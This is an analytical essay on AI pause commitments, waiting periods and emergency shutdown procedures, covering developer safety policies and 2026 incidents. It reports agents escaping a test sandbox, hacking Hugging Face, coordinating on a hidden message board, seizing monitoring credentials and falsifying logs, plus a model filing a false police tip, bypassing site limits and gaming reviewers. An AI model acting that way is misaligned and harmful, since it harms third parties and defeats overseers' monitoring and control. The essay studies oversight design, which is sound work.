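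A year later, Anthropic loosened these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area its tests were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic (2026) describes both lapses as posing minimal risk. The new version allowed six months between tests and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. It also replaced preselected tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had automatically required stricter safeguards, but now it only prompted further testing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives sensible reasons for each change, such as the danger that fixed tests would miss new risks. But the changes left more of the decision to the company's judgment.

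The biological weapons threshold was the first to matter in practice. According to Anthropic (2026), its models eventually passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, developers have built more powerful models. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 for the relevant models as a precaution, without knowing whether they had crossed the threshold.

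Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. That may be right, but the company changed the requirement just before having to meet it.

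Anthropic's May 2025 decision to activate extra safeguards shows that a developer can act on an ambiguous test. Because the safeguards were ready and, by Anthropic's account, manageable, the decision doesn't show that the company would have paused development. Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and acting would prevent 100 units of harm if it has. Safeguards that impose a burden of 5 units are worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so the company should activate them. A pause that imposes a burden of 50 units is worthwhile only above 50%. Evidence that justifies extra safeguards can therefore be much too weak to justify a halt.

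### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and the implied promise to pause whenever the company could not keep risks acceptably low.

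Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, so competitors would probably keep going if Anthropic stopped. And a single company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

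The second reason is competition, which makes unilateral promises hard to keep. But Anthropic could foresee competition in 2023, and its policy already had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Using the clause would have required Anthropic to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

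Anthropic's old policy started with strict requirements, which the company could relax if its rivals were careless. Version 3.0 starts with weaker requirements, which the company has to strengthen only if its rivals are careful or far behind. The new policy therefore favours continuing development when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which must be common, whereas the old one favoured a pause.

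Karnofsky accepts that moving away from implied pauses was the biggest change in version 3.0. In the parts of his defence that Williams and Freund cite, he stresses how much work even ASL-3 took and doubts that governments will regulate enough to solve the competition problem. The company also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because staff had a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold if declaring that it had could force a pause. Countries have the same problem when they hesitate to report an outbreak for fear of travel bans.

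Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, with reservations. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain every three to six months why it considers the remaining risk justified. But they expect the change to make the release of a dangerously unsafe model more likely. They also think a pause would have been a convincing warning to the world because it is costly, unlike a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency, and they criticise Anthropic for largely "grading its own homework".

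Other critics regard the change as a broken promise. Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people took this to be binding. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing to build AI that can build itself. A public statement that Tegmark signed that month called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers also cited the dropped commitment to pause. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it did so openly. But it said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where the promise might have forced it to stop, so people who had relied on the promise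 lost it just as it was becoming useful.

### What the policy requires now

In Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it were two months ahead and its rivals kept working, it would have promised to delay at most two months. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

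Neither promise applies to a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. A voluntary halt would be hardest to choose in that situation, which Anthropic cites to explain why it rewrote the policy. The company can still pause at any time and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. If they want to go ahead largely because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must also approve.

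The threshold is hard to measure. One way to cross it is for AI to double the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement in effective compute, a doubled year brings 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Nobody can observe what the pace would have been without much help from AI, so the company has to estimate it and compare the estimate with the actual pace. The company has also revised the definition twice since February. The July revision clarified that AI can greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors keep overall progress steady or slowing.

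METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures an implied 1.97-fold speed-up in progress. In the 9-fold example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, when the threshold is 81-fold. No one can estimate the speed of research accurately enough to distinguish the two. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

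An outsider can't check the answer either. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform on it, so a low score is not always reassuring.

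On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Relying on a forecast makes sense, since Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast makes the decision even harder for others to check.

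The declaration activated plans for better security, closer recording and analysis of the company's own AI development, and more thorough checks of its models' behaviour, but it did not trigger a halt. It also requires an outside reviewer to examine any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. This fits the argument that companies are more willing to admit crossing a threshold when the admission doesn't force them to stop. It is weak evidence, though, because securities law also makes it risky to omit an important fact from a prospectus.

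Anthropic then slowed down in ways its policy did not require. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed a training run by six weeks. A company can therefore choose to pause without a binding rule, but the people who made that choice can reverse it at any time.

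### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote different provisions for halting development. Under OpenAI's original framework, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, only models with a risk score of "'high' or below can be developed further". The company counted safeguards when it scored a model, so a "critical" score meant that the danger remained even with protections in place. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company would either "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

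Both companies revised their frameworks in 2025:

| Policy | What can cause a halt | What the developer promises | How it can avoid the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | A model nears a threshold before its safeguards are ready | To pause training and deployment | A rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards (from 2024) |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful | To delay "as needed" | It loses the lead, or lacks strong evidence about its rivals |
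| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model with "critical" capability, if OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | To halt further development | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches a warning level and the available safeguards may not be enough | To respond, possibly by putting development on hold | It chooses another response |

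OpenAI's promise is the firmest of the three more recent ones because it requires a halt to development under a stated condition. But "critical" is a very high level, and a model can be dangerous well before reaching it. OpenAI put a training run on hold after its agents' attack in July 2026, not because of a capability score. Google DeepMind promises to have a plan, but the plan need not include stopping. All three companies run the tests that determine whether their promises apply, and they can all rewrite those promises.

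### A wait that applies to every new model

A rule based on elapsed time doesn't need a precise measurement of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes such a rule for US legislation, among other measures. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to keep AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them.

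As an experiment, Anthropic's staff won't use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this period.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed design for how an outsider could enforce such a wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights that would change if anyone altered them. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety tests, though it could continue training. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a newly corrected model could counter one already doing harm.

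This design still has to define which models are "substantially more capable" and therefore have to wait. But it compares each new version with the last one that completed a wait, so a developer can't avoid the rule by improving in small steps. If "substantially" meant 20% better and each version improved by 5%, the fourth version would have to wait. Deciding whether a model is clearly better than an earlier one is also much easier than deciding whether it could help someone build a weapon.

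The most common objection is that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people:

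| Milestone | Delay from a wait of 60 to 90 days | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) | 37 days |

These are uncertain forecasts, but there is a simple reason why the delays are short. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make them s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days costs them

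W × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. A 60-day wait costs 10 days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and 30 days if it would double the speed. The rule therefore slows development most when a new model is a large advance, without anyone having to measure the advance.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day version and imagines that only six more generations of models might remain before AI reaches a decisive level. Six such waits add up to 84 days, and under the formula the resulting delay would be shorter than that. Lifland considers the proposal a good first step but wants a much longer slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate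 is slightly too low.

Waiting is also meant to allow time to test a model before it can influence its successor, which estimates of delay leave out. Two months of testing could reveal a serious flaw even if the wait hardly slowed progress. But annawang warns that some problems are hard to find in a short period, such as those that arise when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time. When the wait ends, the developer can use the model whatever the tests have found, unless someone has the power to stop the developer.

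Amodei therefore also wants the government to have a defined legal process for blocking the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. This relies on human judgment, so officials would again have to interpret ambiguous evidence. Lifland expects their decisions to be contested but still prefers officials to companies that judge their own products. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than danger.

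Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He does make an if-then commitment that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he specifies no test for that condition.

### Does the record support binding the decision?

The case for committing to a halt in advance assumes that halting looks right beforehand and that incentives later turn against it. Anthropic's history supports both assumptions to some extent. While the dangerous capabilities were still hypothetical, the company promised to pause. It withdrew the promise as they came closer, and gave competition as a main reason. Competition remains strong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build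 its future models. But no company has yet refused a pause that its own threshold required, and Anthropic's voluntary delays in November 2026 show that its incentives don't always favor continuing.

It is less clear whether Anthropic was wrong to change its mind. The company had learned that its tests were worse than it had hoped, which is a good reason to change a rule, but competition was not new. A law binding every serious developer would address competition but not the weakness of the tests.

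The hardest task has been to write a rule that identifies the right conditions and still binds when they arise. After three years of revisions, researchers with access to confidential data couldn't agree on whether Anthropic had crossed its most important threshold, and by then crossing it no longer required a halt. A regulator could prevent a company from rewriting the rule, but would face the same ambiguous tests. That favours having an outside body enforce simpler triggers, such as a waiting period or a limit on computing power, even though they will sometimes delay harmless models.

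Nobody knows whether an unnecessary halt would do less harm than hesitation, because no capability threshold has ever halted a company's development. The closest evidence is Anthropic's activation of ASL-3, which may have been unnecessary but was a burden the company could bear. A 60-day wait for one model would probably also be bearable if every competitor had to wait. An indefinite halt could be a far greater burden, and the ASL-3 activation is little evidence of how great.

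## Stopping an AI system that is already running

People can argue for months about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they may have only hours to stop an agent that is attacking someone. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop the agents but failed each time for a different reason.

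### From the first warning to the stop

The agents were taking a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, but intended to keep them off the internet and separate from each other. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
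| Late May | One team notices an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The warning's significance does not reach the leaders who later handle the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to one of the tests | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service, and responders find signs of a break-in | Opens a security incident, takes the service offline and revokes credentials |
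| 7 July | Repairs are in place | Resumes the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents get back onto the internet, turn to Hugging Face from about 10 July and break in on 11 July | Nothing, because it does not know |
| 19 July | A security alert arrives at 12:03 UTC | Begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | Investigators connect the agents to the Hugging Face attack | Blocks the test completely and tells the public |

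The decision of 27 June is the clearest failure of human judgment. The alert was correct, and the responders traced it to the right test and found the message board, but they advised against stopping. In a test of hacking ability, suspicious activity can easily look like the task the agents were assigned.

On 5 July the responders repaired the damaged service, but they did not understand that the agents were working together. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

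After that, OpenAI had no signal because its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, the agents gained control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent with such credentials might be able to silence the next alert, so an emergency stop should not depend on equipment the agent can reach.

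Carrying out the shutdown took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt every test of a given kind at once.

By 19 July the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with stopping the activity on their side. Many of the attacking agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could not establish why so many did. OpenAI's own stop came too late to protect Hugging Face, which makes this a missed emergency.

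An automatic trigger might have helped on 27 June and 19 July, when the alarms were correct and people decided wrongly or slowly. It could not have helped between those dates without a working monitor, and it would not have prevented the early restart.

### Thirty minutes to disprove an alarm

For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to conclusively determine that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

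In June, responders could let the test continue because they thought a stop was unnecessary. Under the new rule, any remaining doubt leads to a pause, and they could hardly have called the June alert false after tracing it to a real cause. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts. If the system had rated that alert lower, the same people would still have used their own judgment, so how OpenAI ranks its alerts matters as much as the deadline.

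OpenAI has also found that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the 30-minute rule, that would have left plenty of time to stop them. The finding is encouraging, but it was made in hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. If the present monitors include those improvements, they may do less well against an unfamiliar attack. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, which was outside the scope of their investigation.

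OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff did not respond within a short time. The rule would then truly stop tests by default, which would bring OpenAI closer to its goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

The main argument for going that far is speed. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in the July attack. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to assess it. At the rate of the July attack, agents could take nearly 300 actions in that hour.

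In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. Pausing them within the first hour would probably have prevented most of that, although they had already obtained some credentials by then. Other kinds of harm take only one action, so a pause within an hour could come too late.

### Blocking the action first

Anthropic uses a fully automatic stop in some of its tests. In July it discovered three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that Anthropic built in response. When the classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action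 before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

The person comes last in this sequence, which is reasonable because a false stop wastes only one test run. Human review can also make a good alarm less effective. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers made these mistakes even though their work was much less urgent than responding to an attack in progress.

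Automatic stops need more care during training, when a model learns from rewards. If the model loses a reward when it is caught, it may learn to hide the forbidden behaviour instead of stopping it. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid encouraging evasion.

Developers can also train a model to stop by itself. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and either asking for help or stopping safely.

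Some agents refused to take part in the July attack, but about 700 of the roughly 1,200 that used the message board joined in. One agent paused because it doubted that the attack was authorised, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to go ahead. A model's own restraint is a useful safeguard, but here it was far too unreliable to replace a way to stop the agents from outside.

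### Monitors in the wrong place

An automatic stop works only where its monitor is running. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Both companies' monitoring therefore had gaps in tests where they had deliberately weakened the models' other safeguards.

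In one of the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests, agents took sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes the institute promised to make before resuming its riskiest tests.

Wider monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Monitoring $100 million of activity would therefore cost about $20 million, which gives a company a reason to exempt work that looks harmless. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. For its newer Astra models, it monitors all work that uses tools. Fixed requirements like these leave less room to misjudge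 which work is risky.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, so even a monitor in the right place may become less useful.

Agents may also falsify what a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the agent records they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test, not human investigators. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. An automatic trigger needs a similarly separate record, because otherwise an agent could avoid being stopped by editing the evidence.

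### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and suggested it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out about the form.

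The tip did little harm because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. But a 30-minute rule would not have helped even if an alarm had sounded immediately, because the model had finished as soon as it submitted the form. Only a check before submission could have stopped the tip.

The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude had also submitted a sensitive form on another real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that these actions were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

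Anthropic nevertheless responded with a very broad stop. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A blanket suspension makes sense when detection has taken months, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise which model is about to misbehave.

Suspending evaluations also stops harmless tests. In its August guidance, Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need internet access, and a model may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one. A suspension does not cover the company's other internal use of Claude, where some of the unintended actions had occurred.

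### Pausing training by choice

OpenAI's response to the July attack went beyond the agents involved. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

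The pause was mostly discretionary, though a capability threshold played some part. OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Its policy had committed it to pausing at that level. But on 7 August OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached it, and did not conclude that it had until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Company leaders chose to act on incomplete evidence and decided which training to pause and for how long.

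People can also notice warning signs that nobody thought to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic staff saw a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. A preset trigger probably would not have been designed to detect these notes, which were one sign that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

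The weakness of discretionary pauses is that outsiders have little idea when to expect them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping altogether.

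### A stop ordered by an official

In all these cases the companies decided for themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in September 2026, would also let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop.

The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves the decision to human judgment but limits when the Secretary can use it. After consulting two other senior officials, the Secretary must first determine that one of these incidents has occurred:

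- Someone or something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system has done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system has concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The developer or operator has lost control, for example because the system is pursuing a goal that neither intended.

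Only the second requires deaths or financial losses, so the Secretary could often act before a disaster. A prediction that something will go wrong, however convincing, would not be enough. The response must also be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so it could mean suspending one account or shutting down the whole system.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A company therefore cannot keep a dangerous system running by delaying, but a mistaken order could last a week before the Secretary had to reconsider it. That is a long time if hospitals depend on the system, so the requirement to choose a proportionate response matters.

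The bill might not have covered the July attack, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that breaking into another company was no longer part of that test, but officials might lose time settling the question. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done.

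The Secretary would also need to hear about an incident quickly. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. OpenAI went public two days after its 19 July alert, much faster than the bill would require.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is severe for the smallest companies covered, which have $500 million in annual revenue from the technology. But a company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by switching the model off. The government could also take such a company to court.

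## Combining rule and judgment, and deciding when to restart

OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives people a limited time to overrule an alarm, while the AI Kill Switch Act limits when an official can order a stop. Designers can also combine rules and judgment in other ways, each suited to a different kind of danger.

### Five mixed designs

A default stop, with its fixed time for a veto, suits systems whose alarms are often wrong and whose harm builds up slowly enough for someone to investigate. Perez found a version of it in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which covered the small explosive charges that crews clipped to the rails to warn the next train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of a further signal as a sign of danger. Default stops typically fail when reviewers explain away a real alarm. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte,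 Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but staff blamed a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the pipes, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

Another design has the machine take a small step at once and leaves the larger decision to a person. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying to a user who showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. Perez suggests similar delays for AI agents, such as holding a bank transfer before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. The design works well if a mistaken first step does little harm. The usual problem is that the person responds too slowly. A user in crisis may be worse off if the chatbot goes silent and no moderator appears for an hour.

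Graduated measures are useful when early signs don't show how serious a problem is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and shutting it down. The organisations using the agent would set the threshold for each response. However, the harm may grow while people work through the steps one at a time. Under China's rules for generative AI, for example, regulators normally order a suspension only after warnings, official criticism and an order to correct the problem.

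A graduated design therefore needs written conditions for skipping to the last step. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes three for tests of AI agents: the activity could affect real systems or people, it has exceeded agreed limits, or staff can no longer monitor it adequately. Until one of these conditions is met, evaluators might let an agent that has escaped an inner test environment continue inside an outer one to see what it does next.

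A system's permission to run can also expire unless someone renews it. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that would run only with a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews. This suits systems that a stop order might not reach. If danger appears at a random moment, the system keeps running for half the renewal interval on average, which is 2.5 minutes for a five-minute permission but 15 days for a 30-day licence. Renewal can become a formality, and a fault at the office that issues the keys could stop every chip at once. An agent could also use the same mechanism against its operators. Lu warns that a program might start a task when the agent's regular signal stops, so staff have to disable that task before they stop the agent.

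Finally, an outside body can hold the power to stop a system, as aviation regulators do. This is most useful when the operator loses money by stopping. But outsiders usually know less about the system, and the only measure available to them may stop more than necessary. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

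The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could do the same. If that finding is right, the suspension may have been a false stop, although Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

### Comparing three procedures

Suppose a company gets 200 severe alerts a year, of which 4 are real. A false stop causes a loss of 1 unit, and a real incident causes a loss of 0.5 units for every minute it continues. The company could stop the system at every alert, stop it after 30 minutes unless reviewers clear the alert, or wait six hours for confirmation. Reviewers can clear 95% of the false alerts within the 30 minutes.

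| Procedure | Cost of false stops | Cost of real incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 196 | 0 | 196 |
| 30-minute default stop | 9.8 | 4 × 30 × 0.5 = 60 | About 70 |
| Wait six hours | 0 | 4 × 360 × 0.5 = 720 | 720 |

The default stop is best here because the reviewers prevent 186 false stops a year, while the delay adds only 60 units of harm. If incidents caused more than about 1.55 units of harm a minute, stopping immediately would be better.

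The result also depends on the reviewers recognising real alerts. If they wrongly dismiss one of the four and it runs for six hours, that incident adds 180 units and the year's total rises to about 235. On average, the default stop remains better as long as reviewers dismiss fewer than about 19% of real alerts. If a second person checked the dismissal and caught the mistake within an hour of the alert, the incident would add 30 units instead of 180, and the total would be about 85.

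A shorter limit might be better still. If reviewers could clear 80% of false alerts in 10 minutes, the total would be about 59. The company could also pause the suspicious agent automatically while reviewers decide about the wider system. If each pause adds 0.1 units to the total and prevents 80% of the harm during the half-hour, the total would be about 41.

These averages can leave out a rare disaster. Suppose that once every ten years, an additional incident does 50 units of harm a minute. Half an hour of delay causes 1,500 units of harm, or 150 a year on average. That brings the default stop's total to about 220, so stopping immediately becomes the better choice.

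The example also leaves out the reviewers' pay, the disruption from justified stops, and dangers that raise no alert. It assumes harm grows steadily, but an agent can delete a database in one action. It also assumes people and agents don't adapt. Staff who face 196 false stops a year may disable the alarm, and an agent that knows about the 30-minute limit may try to finish sooner.

### Falling back on an older model

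A company can make stopping less disruptive by keeping an older, weaker model ready to take over. Anthropic already does this for individual requests. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request of the kind Amazon reported, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8.

In the earlier example of a stop that costs $1 million and could prevent $20 million of harm, the operator should stop if the danger is more than 5% likely. If an older model could take over enough of the work to cut the cost of stopping to $200,000, the threshold would fall to 1%. Even if there were a 50% chance that the older model had the same flaw, the threshold would be only 2%.

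A fallback can also change which procedure is best. If it reduced the cost of a false stop from 1 unit to 0.2, stopping at every alert would cost about 39 units a year, while the 30-minute default stop would cost about 62. Most of the default stop's cost comes from waiting, which a fallback doesn't reduce.

Customers have to test their software with the older model beforehand. That model may also have the same problem. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so switching to it would not have removed the ability that worried the government. For essential services, Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when the AI is unavailable, such as a hospital's ability to decide which patients need care first. That might require paper records and trained staff as well as another model.

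### What a restart should require

People often have to stop a system with little evidence because waiting is dangerous. Once the system is in a safe state, they usually have time to find out more. OpenAI did not take that time in July 2026, when it repaired the damaged service and resumed its tests before it understood what the agents were doing.

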